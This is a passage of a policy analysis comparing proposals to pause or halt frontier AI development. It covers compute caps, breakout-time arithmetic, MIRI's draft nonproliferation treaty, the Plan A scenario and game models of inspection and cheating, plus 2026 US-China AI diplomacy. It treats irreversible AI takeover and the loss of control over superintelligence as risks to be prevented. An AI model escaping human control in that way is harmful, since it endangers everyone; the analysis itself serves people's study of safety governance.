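Lifland and colleagues give another reason why the leader's restraint would slow its followers. If American companies pace themselves, Chinese companies have less capable models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal. Racing could leave the United States with a smaller lead where it matters most, because China might steal superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. If Chinese dominance became imminent, the United States could speed up again. Lifland and colleagues think domestic pacing can gain "at most a year or so" unless China regulates its own companies.

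The simplest measure they propose is a temporary pause on making models more capable, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. They see it as a stopgap, after which the government might reserve, say, 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish, or allow AI research only with models at least nine months old. The AI Futures Project has since estimated how much delay some measures of this kind would produce.

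Waiting periods are a milder form of the nine-month rule. Lifland estimates their effect on the automation of both white-collar work and AI research. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Wait before a new model may help to build the next | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
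| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The second milestone is delayed more because the waits add up over successive generations of models. These delays depend on the longer waiting period starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement, an assumption Lifland calls generous. Even the 14-day wait, if kept up, causes a longer delay than the two or three days from Anthropic's six-week postponement.

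A cap on compute would do much more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies move most of their compute away from capabilities research, with auditors checking how they use their chips. In their illustration, a company starts with 64% of its compute on capabilities research. They roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year.

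How much a delay reduces risk depends on when it comes. Lifland and colleagues most want extra time late in the process, when models are more dangerous but also more useful for safety research. Gan finds that this can backfire if China keeps racing. Making researchers use older models lowers the chance of catastrophe from the leader's own AI from 75% to 68%, but raises the chance of one from either country from 80% to 87%. The leader slows down most when its models are already very capable, so the follower, which has learned less about safety, catches up. Putting 5% of compute into capabilities research and 25% into safety from the start lowers the chance of a catastrophe from either country to 41%. These percentages depend on invented levels of danger and on the assumption that the danger ends once one country reaches the final milestone. But the point about timing is plausible, and it is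 a reason not to rely on a waiting period alone while a rival is close behind.

Even a successful year would leave a great deal of risk. In one example, Lifland and colleagues suppose that racing carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that careful regulation could reduce it to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spread over a year and three frontier companies, a 40% risk is roughly 1% per company per month. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight-hours.

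Lifland's objection that safety needs many years applies as much when rivals would need a year to catch up as when the lead is shorter. He disagrees with what he takes to be Amodei's view, that the right domestic choices could make the risk very small without much help from abroad. Lifland does not expect researchers to learn within a year or two how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even if AI does much of the work. Larsen and Dean also think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent a takeover, and they would use it to set up a more durable international arrangement.

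## The view that a halt is safe only if outsiders cannot reach superintelligence first

If a year is too short to learn how to control superintelligence, a halt has to outlast any lead. On the third view it can, but only while the halting states are able to stop an outsider's run for superintelligence before it succeeds. Put exactly, a halt is safe only while

breakout time > time to detect + time to decide + time for the response to take effect.

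The three terms on the right add up to the response time. In an invented example, an outsider needs nine months to reach superintelligence after deciding to go ahead. The halting states take four months to notice, two to decide what to do and two to make their response work, so they stop the outsider one month before it would succeed. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Change | Breakout time (months) | Response time (months) | Margin (months) |
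|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 1 |
| A defector gives early warning | 9 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 3 |
| The outsider hides its work better | 9 | 6 + 2 + 2 = 10 | −1 |
| Allies disagree about the evidence | 9 | 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 | 0 |
| Sanctions fail and the allies try something else | 9 | 4 + 2 + 5 = 11 | −2 |
| Better algorithms shorten the breakout by a third | 6 | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 | −2 |

A margin of one month gives little protection, because nobody will know these numbers exactly. Suppose the standard error is three months for the estimate of breakout time, two months for detection time, and one month for each of the other estimates. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the halting states have only about a 60% chance of acting in time. For a 95% chance, they would need a margin of more than six months, and therefore a breakout time of more than fourteen months.

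*AI breakout time*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, builds this kind of allowance into the design of a halt. It follows the old nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The essay proposes a breakout time of two to three years for AI, so that the true time is very likely to be at least one year even if the estimate is badly wrong. It would also choose where to halt based on how long it would take to get from there to a dangerous level of AI, since a harmless level may still be too close to a dangerous one, especially as research speeds up near the end.

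That target is hard to meet. The essay estimates that AI is only one to two years from improving itself without people, and suggests destroying the weights of the strongest models, including GPT-6. But developers could still start from the best open-weights models, which it estimates are six to eight months behind. At the recent pace of progress, destroying the weights would therefore raise the breakout time to between 18 and 32 months. Tight limits on chips would have to provide the rest of the time needed.

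All this assumes that the outsider starts racing toward superintelligence at a definite moment. If it never stopped developing frontier AI, the halting states don't need to detect a start, but the time they have left to act keeps shrinking. If the outsider is nine months from superintelligence when the others halt, and they need four months to decide and act, they have to start within five months. So on this view, states cannot sustain a long halt alongside a large, openly racing outsider unless they stop it or bring it into the halt.

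### Stopping the outsider, or restarting

States that have halted can respond to a breakout by stopping it, with anything from sanctions to sabotage to force, or by restarting their own development and trying to reach superintelligence first.

Restarting takes much longer to work. In the example, the halting states have used six of the nine months by the time they decide. If they stopped at the level where the outsider started, they have three months to do what takes the outsider nine, so they must work three times as fast. Parrack estimates that doubling research speed takes about four times the compute, which implies that tripling it takes about nine times. That is the entire compute advantage he attributes to the United States over China, and American companies would have to pool their compute in one project to use it.

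They could do this only if, during the halt, they had kept chips networked for training, researchers in practice, the latest weights, and perhaps a large training run planned down to the code. But a state this prepared would have a very short breakout time of its own. If readiness cut that time from eighteen months to six, a partner that needed eight months to respond could no longer count on stopping the state from cheating. The partner would probably want the same readiness, and soon both would be a few months from superintelligence while officially halted. Researchers also stay in practice mainly by doing research, which the halt is meant to stop.

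Even a restart that members haven't prepared for can end a halt. In *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out that members with their own chips may abandon the agreement and race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) if they doubt that an outsider can be stopped. A halt can therefore collapse even when no outsider could reach superintelligence first, because a member government believes that one could.

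### How the Institute's draft tries to meet the condition

The most detailed attempt to meet this condition is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at MIRI and think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. They estimate that if only the United States halted, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both halted but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that nearly every other country joins.

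Most of the draft's provisions are meant to slow a breakout. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of existing models above 10^23. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The 10^24 limit is low enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025 and took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit there because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because they expect algorithms to improve.

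The draft agreement requires any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility. With 16 H100s, a developer would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A hidden cluster of a thousand H100s is more worrying because it would reach 10^24 in under twelve days, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments could reliably find a site of that size. They think sites with 10,000 are probably findable. The draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train, and lets the coalition cap chip production so that no member can stockpile chips for a quick breakout. A state that kept the ability to restart quickly would be violating the purpose of the agreement, and probably its terms.

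Coalition members may not normally sell outsiders AI chips or the equipment to make them. MIRI expects this to work because a few companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Outsiders' existing chips will wear out or become obsolete. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips inside the coalition, but members could withdraw that access.

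People can carry know-how out of the coalition even if its chips don't leave. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of whom are critical to frontier development. So a small number of emigrants could considerably shorten an outsider's breakout. The draft requires members to prevent their citizens and companies from funding, teaching, hosting or otherwise helping banned research anywhere, and MIRI proposes paying former AI developers to do safer work. It would also encourage countries to join by offering access to the coalition's chips for permitted uses and helping poorer countries with costs.

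Members would share intelligence and offer asylum to whistleblowers to speed up detection. The draft also sets deadlines to speed up decisions. A member accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, and it must admit inspectors within 24 hours once the governing council calls for an inspection. But that council initially consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had a council of fifteen that could order inspections by majority vote. It appeared on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A great power suspected of a violation could have lost such a vote, though it might not have joined a treaty with that rule. Neither version can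 require a non-member to admit inspectors.

If diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans fail, a member may take what the draft calls protective actions. These include sabotaging computer systems, seizing chips and, as a last resort, destroying data centres. To save time, one member can act alone on credible evidence, and the council reviews the action afterwards. Under the draft's definitions, any unauthorised training above the limits also counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the coalition can start responding when an outsider passes 10^24 operations instead of waiting until it is close to success. The drawback is that an outsider training an ordinary commercial model like those of 2025 would qualify as a target.

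MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, published in May 2026, describes members' duties to one another more mildly. Members need not enforce the ban on outsiders themselves, but they must help, or at least not hinder, others' reasonable efforts to enforce it. If every member waits for another to act, the response could come very late.

Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed for a breakout if the coalition destroyed existing chips and shut down the factories. They chose to keep the chips because existing AI is very useful and because they are optimistic that inspectors can check what the chips are doing. The draft therefore allows a shorter breakout time and relies on a short response time to make up for it.

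### Why a coalition and not nonproliferation

Many of these measures come from nuclear treaties, but MIRI thinks nuclear nonproliferation is a poor model for the whole regime. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down. Yet India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining, and North Korea joined, left and then built them. The rest of the world has survived these failures. *If Anyone Builds It* treats even one superintelligence built by a non-signatory as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange, so a regime that let four countries build one would have failed completely.

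MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) therefore proposes the defensive military alliance as a better analogy. It lists rivals who fought together against a greater danger, such as Athens and Sparta against Persia, the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Germany, and Chinese Nationalists and Communists against Japan. Unlike nonproliferation, which leaves the dangerous technology with those who already have it, this coalition would keep it from everyone, including its own leaders. The analogy also helps explain why members might accept high costs. The United States spent more than 40% of its GDP on the Second World War at the peak, and MIRI expects a halt to cost far less.

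An alliance also aims to defeat a threat, while a deterrent only discourages it. MIRI thinks deterrence will fail because some powerful people believe they can win the race and would take the risk. Because MIRI expects this failure, its timing condition is strict. If fear of later punishment could hold outsiders back, a slow response might be enough.

MIRI acknowledges the objection that the threat is not clear, external or defeatable, and it hopes the danger will become clear in time. The dates in its list of seven alliances suggest another difficulty. The longest lasted ten years and three lasted about two, while a halt might have to last for decades. Most of the alliances also formed against an enemy whose armies were already advancing. A coalition against superintelligence has to form before its enemy exists and, if it succeeds, stay together without an enemy to remind members why they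 joined.

### Is the condition necessary?

A halt could turn out well even if outsiders were able to reach superintelligence first, because they might not try. Japan could probably build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly and has chosen not to. An outsider might also try and fail, or its leaders might come to fear superintelligence. But if outsiders cannot reach superintelligence first, the halting states' safety doesn't depend on outsiders' choices or on luck.

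Having enough time to respond isn't quite sufficient either. The response also has to work, and the halting states need enough time against every outsider in every year of the halt.

A halt is not safe if outsiders could reach superintelligence first, but it may still be better than no halt. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some outsider tries to build superintelligence, a 40% chance that the response then comes too late, and certain catastrophe if it does. The total risk is 8%. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. Anyone who accepts that figure for a world without a halt should slightly prefer the halt, and someone who thinks the race is far deadlier should strongly prefer it. Scher and colleagues seem to agree that an imperfect halt can be worthwhile, since they think even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially.

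### If superintelligence is not decisive

The condition rests on the assumption that halting states could not recover if outsiders reached superintelligence first. Scher and colleagues build this into their definition of superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which would make a late response useless. But AI that surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work might not be able to destroy humanity, or might stay under the control of the state that owns it and give that state only faster growth and better medicine. Halting states that acted two months late would then have fallen behind, but could try to catch up. Bauschard's doubts about what a lead is worth apply here too.

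Even if superintelligence is not decisive, some weaker capabilities could be disastrous by themselves, and an outsider would reach those sooner. *AI breakout time* counts one of these, the ability to help a small group design a pandemic virus, as dangerous too. Scher and colleagues add that defences may lag even where they eventually succeed. For instance, governments might eventually secure all critical computer systems, but attackers could have better AI for a while first. The halting states would therefore still need a response time shorter than the breakout time to the worst of these lesser dangers.

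### Force against a nuclear-armed outsider

The draft's precedents for protective action include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither country had nuclear weapons. After North Korea tested one in 2006, it faced sanctions, which Scher and colleagues admit did not stop its programme. These cases therefore give little reason to think that states will bomb a nuclear power's most valued facilities, or that the nuclear power would tolerate it. Under the draft, members agree not to treat a properly limited strike as aggression, but an outsider has made no such promise.

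Whether force would be worth the risk depends largely on how dangerous superintelligence is. Suppose an outsider has a 50% chance of building it unless the coalition strikes, and that a strike would certainly work but would add ten percentage points to the risk of nuclear war. Suppose also that the two catastrophes are equally bad. If superintelligence has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the strike removes five points of risk and adds ten. If the chance is 90%, it removes 45 and adds ten. The break-even point is 20%. It would be higher if strikes often failed, and lower for anyone who thinks extinction is much worse than a nuclear war with survivors. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% risk of extinction is enough to justify a halt, but it may not be enough to justify the force their halt ultimately depends on.

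MIRI replies that states which understood the danger would consider striking anyway. It presents the agreement as a way to avert war, because the agreement gives those states inspections, a process for disputes and agreed lesser measures to try first. Scher and colleagues also think that stating plainly when force is allowed makes anyone less likely to have to use it. Their best answer is probably the coalition's membership. If the United States, China and the chip-making countries joined, the remaining nuclear powers would have few chips and would need years to reach superintelligence, which would give sanctions time to work. If China stayed out, the coalition would have to threaten the outsider closest to the frontier, which is also among those best able to retaliate.

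### What the authors concede about algorithms

Better algorithms weaken any limit on chips, and Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. A single advance can bring a larger gain. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed sevenfold, which equals around two years of progress. Scher and colleagues also say that the agreement would fail if someone succeeded with a quite different way of building AI that needed little compute.

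Banning research inside the coalition slows algorithmic progress, and the head of the agreement's technical body could tighten the limits immediately for up to thirty days without the council's approval. But neither measure binds an outsider. MIRI grants that an outsider's better algorithms could cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, though it thinks this would take a state with little compute many years. A month later, MIRI published an analysis titled *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. After one year, 16 chips would do the work of 48 if algorithms became three times as efficient, and the work of 960 if they became sixty times as efficient. The higher figure is for catching up with others, which should get harder once the leaders have stopped, but it makes "many years" look less certain.

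In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed their agreement would be enough if governments adopted it at once, but warned that delay could make it inadequate. One reason was that AI in summer 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much just by running, so inspectors could concentrate on training. By autumn 2026, Amodei was citing AI's growing role in building its successors as a reason to slow down. A coalition formed now would probably have to monitor what existing models are doing as well. Scher and colleagues expected such monitoring to require more intrusive checks, and thought it might become impossible at some level of capability.

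## The view that restraint lasts if rivals share it and can check it

On the fourth view, it is better for a coalition to include China, because a coalition without China has to threaten the rival closest to the frontier. If the United States and China both stop, neither falls behind the other, and MIRI estimates that the next closest developer would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up. The main danger is then that one of the two countries cheats.

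People who hold this view rely on inspections, but they can require less of them than MIRI does. The deal may last as long as both governments expect to do worse by cheating than by keeping it.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a long scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, sets out a detailed plan for such a deal, called Plan A. It recommends the plan without predicting that governments will adopt it, but it does predict what would happen if they did.

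In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence. AI keeps improving under the deal, but slowly, and matches top human experts in 2035. Both countries then pause frontier development until 2040. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in their group's blog announcement that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

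Under the proposal, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters. All AI research becomes public, which lets each government see what the other's developers are doing and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. The proposal also calls for "mutually assured compute destruction", a name that suggests each side could wreck the other's data centres if the deal broke down, much as nuclear powers can retaliate against each other.

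Publishing everything would give away the American lead that Amodei and Parrack want to use. Plan A argues that this lead is worth little, because the winner of the race probably won't be far ahead or slow down alone for safety. It also raises the concern that if a company does manage to align superintelligence, a handful of people, or just one, might control the only superintelligent systems in the world. Open research makes that less likely, while a secret national project, even a very careful one, would make it more likely.

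Csaba Tóth, a reader who commented on the announcement, objected that the plan assumes a lot about politics. American leaders would have to believe by 2028 that there is a race to superintelligence and that it cannot be separated from the rivalry with China, which Tóth thinks most politicians would find absurd. A government that did believe this would probably take over the AI companies. It could still make a deal, but a takeover would be hard to combine with dozens of companies doing their research in public.

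### Why both sides might sign, and why either might cheat

Gan also uses the earlier model of how quickly a follower catches up to ask when a deal like Plan A could hold. The two countries play a game in which each can pause or advance. In the game based on Jervis, a mutual halt was the best outcome for both. Gan makes the more pessimistic assumption that each country would most like to advance in secret while the other pauses.

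In the main example, each of two countries values survival at 1 and full strategic control over the future at 4. If both pause or both advance, they split control evenly. If only one advances and the other doesn't respond in time, the one that advanced gets full control. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A catastrophe destroys everything of value, and it becomes more likely as more countries advance.

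| What happens | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Value to the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It advances, the rival pauses | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| It pauses, the rival advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. But without inspections, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. If the other pauses, advancing raises a country's payoff from 2.5 to 3.2, and if the other advances, it raises it from 0.6 to 1.0. So both race, and each ends up with 1.0.

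Inspections can change this. Suppose that inspectors looking for a secret programme make findings at an average rate of m per month, and that the other country has w months in which a finding still comes early enough to act on. A cheat then escapes with probability e^(−mw). If inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts and both race (assuming it really would restart, which is a separate question). Cheating therefore brings 1.0 for certain plus another 2.2 if it succeeds, and it stops paying when

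1.0 + 2.2 e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5, or mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383.

Both governments must also be willing to accept the cost of inspections. In the example, inspections cost each country 27m, and neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains from the pause. That limits m to about 0.056, or one finding every 18 months on average. At that rate, mw reaches 0.383 only if the window, w, is at least 6.89 months. With a shorter window, inspections good enough to deter cheating would cost each country more than it gains from the pause.

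Deterrence in this sense does not require very good inspections. With a window of 12 months, inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, because a country that gets caught loses so much. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which would lower each country's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause. A government that regards a successful breakout as the end of everything, as MIRI does, would hardly accept a 68% success rate for cheats.

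Even good inspections don't guarantee cooperation. Gan shows that racing remains an equilibrium even when inspections are strong enough to make cooperation possible, because if each government expects the other to cheat, neither gains by pausing alone. Two governments that start out suspicious could therefore sign the agreement and both break it immediately.

### Why the agreement has a clock

Both countries stop advancing their AI during the pause but keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so the speed at which a secret programme can do research doubles with each year it waits to start. A follower that was six months behind when the pause began still has the same capability gap two years later, but could close it in less than half the time.

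| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost to each country of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 |

If the leader can restart at once, it has as long to respond as the follower needs to catch up. After month 18.9, that time is shorter than the necessary 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but the inspections would lower each country's payoff by 1.80, more than the 1.5 the pause is worth, so both would prefer to race.

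A detection deadline set in the original treaty would therefore go out of date. Inspections designed to find any secret programme within a year would be just about adequate on the first day. A year later, a programme that inspectors found after ten months would already have overtaken the leader.

In the game, being overtaken is a decisive loss, but in reality it may not be. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause passes the waiting leader. But if the leader restarts on schedule, it is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, 39.6 months after the pause began. Being overtaken matters only if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, for instance because the follower could use it to attack the leader's data centres.

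### What moves the date

The date at which cooperation fails depends heavily on the assumptions. The table gives the last month the agreement can hold when one assumption changes.

| Change to the main example | Last month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The response takes two months to put into effect | 10.9 |
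| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |
| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Matched safety research helps the pause last longer by making it safer. In the example, it cuts the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country is then less tempted to cheat, and both are willing to pay a little more for inspections. The extra time is lost if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

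Closely matched rivals have less time to react, because a strong follower relies less on copying and so slows down less as it closes the gap. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, which is too short for an agreement unless monitoring gets cheaper. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement would need a window of only 3.45 months, and the two countries could at least begin one.

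Parrack's figures for American and Chinese laboratories implied a catch-up time of about seven months. That barely exceeds 6.89 months, so under the main example's other assumptions the agreement would last only a few weeks.

Gan chose the values of survival and control without evidence, and the game's costs and risks are illustrative too. Those risks are milder than in the rest of the paper, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe and a three-year pause carries 2.3%. With those numbers, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a less dangerous version, where a race carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, the pause is worth so little that the agreement lasts about three days. So 18.9 months is not a forecast of how long a treaty would survive. A more reliable result is that a later breakout takes less time than an earlier one, as long as compute grows and the countries'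 capabilities stand still.

### Could a five-year pause hold?

In the same model, a mutual 12-month pause with safety research lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 27%, but the leader could get to 29% by pausing alone for as long. Including the rival helps because the pause can then last longer, which lowers the chance to 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches the final milestone. If the follower's AI remains dangerous until the follower reaches it too, a 24-month pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

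Plan A's pause is to last 60 months, far longer than any agreement in the table. It would also begin between near equals, since the plan lets other countries' companies catch up. With equal rivals, cheating puts a country ahead immediately, so what matters is how long it needs to gain a decisive lead. Suppose that lead is as much progress as the country could have made in the first Δ months at full speed, had there been no pause. Gan's formula for the time a secret programme needs, if it starts d months into the pause, can be written as

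12 × log₂(1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1)/2^(d/12)) months.

If Δ is 18, a breakout takes 18 months at the start of the pause, 6.5 months after two years, and under two months after four years. The agreement would last for five years only if a breakout still took more than 6.89 months until the scheduled restart was that close. Δ would then have to be about 42, meaning that a decisive lead required three and a half years of full-speed development. Gan assumes only 18 months for the whole full-speed run to AI that surpasses human scientists. Plan A would pause near the end of that run, and nobody knows how far it is from there to a decisive system.

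This calculation is probably too pessimistic about Plan A because it assumes that compute doubles every six months. Compute would then grow about a thousandfold in five years, which seems unlikely, and the two countries could agree to prevent it. If they stopped adding chips, progress toward the calculated date would nearly stop too, apart from any improvement in algorithms. Gan finds that the date depends most on the assumptions about compute growth and the cost of monitoring.

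The formula also assumes that a cheating state can use all the chips that an open national programme would have used. If inspectors have counted the chips, a secret project can use only those its government managed to hide. With 1% of the compute, it would do research at about a tenth of the speed. If it started after four years, it would need roughly 13 months to gain the decisive lead, instead of two months. That is long enough for an agreement on the terms of the main example. Much would still depend on whether inspectors could find the larger hidden clusters, and governments have missed secret weapons programmes before.

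A government could instead expel the inspectors and put its declared chips to work. The other side would know within days, but it might have less than two months to decide and act. If it restarted its own development, it would be starting from a halt against a rival that had planned the move. Threatening to destroy data centres seems better suited to this case, because it can work faster. That threat also brings back the risk of war between nuclear powers, although here both would have accepted it when they signed.

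### What China says about slowing down

Being able to check a pause doesn't help if China doesn't want one. Its leaders readily talk about AI risks and human control, but its foreign ministry called Amodei's September proposal fearmongering. Prominent Chinese scientists don't want to slow down either.

Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao responded to the calls from OpenAI and Anthropic by saying that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report, quotes Gao as saying that China should not hold AI back "simply because of one concern or another". Gao wants regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without limiting the pace of research. As an adviser, Gao does not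 speak for the government, but the remarks are consistent with what the foreign ministry said in September.

Xi Jinping has been more conciliatory. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi told Trump in November that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". 直新闻's *中美元首会晤后首场蓝厅记者会 记者们都在问什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report on a foreign ministry briefing, records that the ministry's spokesman Guo Jiakun had earlier presented the talks with Washington as a way to make AI beneficial and widely available around the world. A government can hold all these positions and still reject a pause if it thinks it can keep AI under control while improving it.

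Many Chinese commentators doubt that Washington's motive is safety. Asia Times (2026) reported that before the September summit, state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. As evidence they cited China's new AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South. They also expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI further, which it did in November with the rule on remote access to advanced chips. The Hong Kong news agency 香港新聞網 complained in *從芯片斷供到算力限流，中國AI換軌提速* that Western commentators were once again predicting that such a rule would slow China considerably. According to the headline, Chinese AI is changing course faster as a result.

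The chip controls in Amodei's September plan make the charge of containment understandable. Even if Amodei cares mainly about safety, accepting the plan would mean China agreeing to stay behind, and Salib thinks it never will.

In Gan's game, too, unequal terms make an agreement more fragile. If the leader gets 60% of the control instead of half, the follower has less to gain from keeping the deal, and the last month at which the deal can hold falls from 18.9 to 2.9. If the leader gets only 45%, that limit rises to 25.7. But the chip controls that Beijing resents also slow a Chinese breakout, giving Washington more time to respond. The United States would have to offer China enough to make the deal worth keeping, without giving it so much compute that it could cheat quickly.

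Plan A largely addresses the complaint about unequal terms, because it makes research public and lets others catch up. It does not address Gao's objection to holding AI back at all. A Chinese government that agreed with Gao would reject even a pause on equal terms, unless its view of the danger changed.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May to start talks on AI between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the summit with helping to make the two countries' dealings on AI more pragmatic.

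At their September summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to open a channel for telling each other about incidents. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese list of outcomes, in *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) from the state broadcaster 央视新闻, uses the ordinary word for artificial intelligence and lists AI seventh of eight points.

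It was not clear which incidents would call for an alert on the U.S.-China AI safety channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November there was still no public word on who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough in September but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. A hotline may stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but a government that is cheating will not use it to report its own violations.

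Bessent wanted the November talks to go somewhat further, and said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is probably the most useful item on the list for a mutual halt, because inspectors from two countries cannot enforce a limit on capabilities unless they agree on how to measure them. But sharing test methods is much easier than opening data centres. Trump had also said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

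After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He added that this has "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories need to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The promise concerns how armies use AI, so both countries can keep it while developing AI as fast as they like. It would also be hard to check, since outsiders can rarely see who approved an attack.

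BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not use that phrase. It records Xi's call for coordination and a joint plan to draw up an "action plan" for relations in general. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) notes that the chip dispute was still open. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. No outcome that either government announced in September or November limits compute or training, or lets one country inspect the other's data centres.

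## The view that resuming development would not protect a halting state

If a rival kept developing frontier AI and neither diplomacy nor force stopped it, a halting state could still restart its own development. On the fifth view, restarting would not make the state any safer. If whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, a state that joins the race gains nothing by finishing first and adds another chance of disaster.

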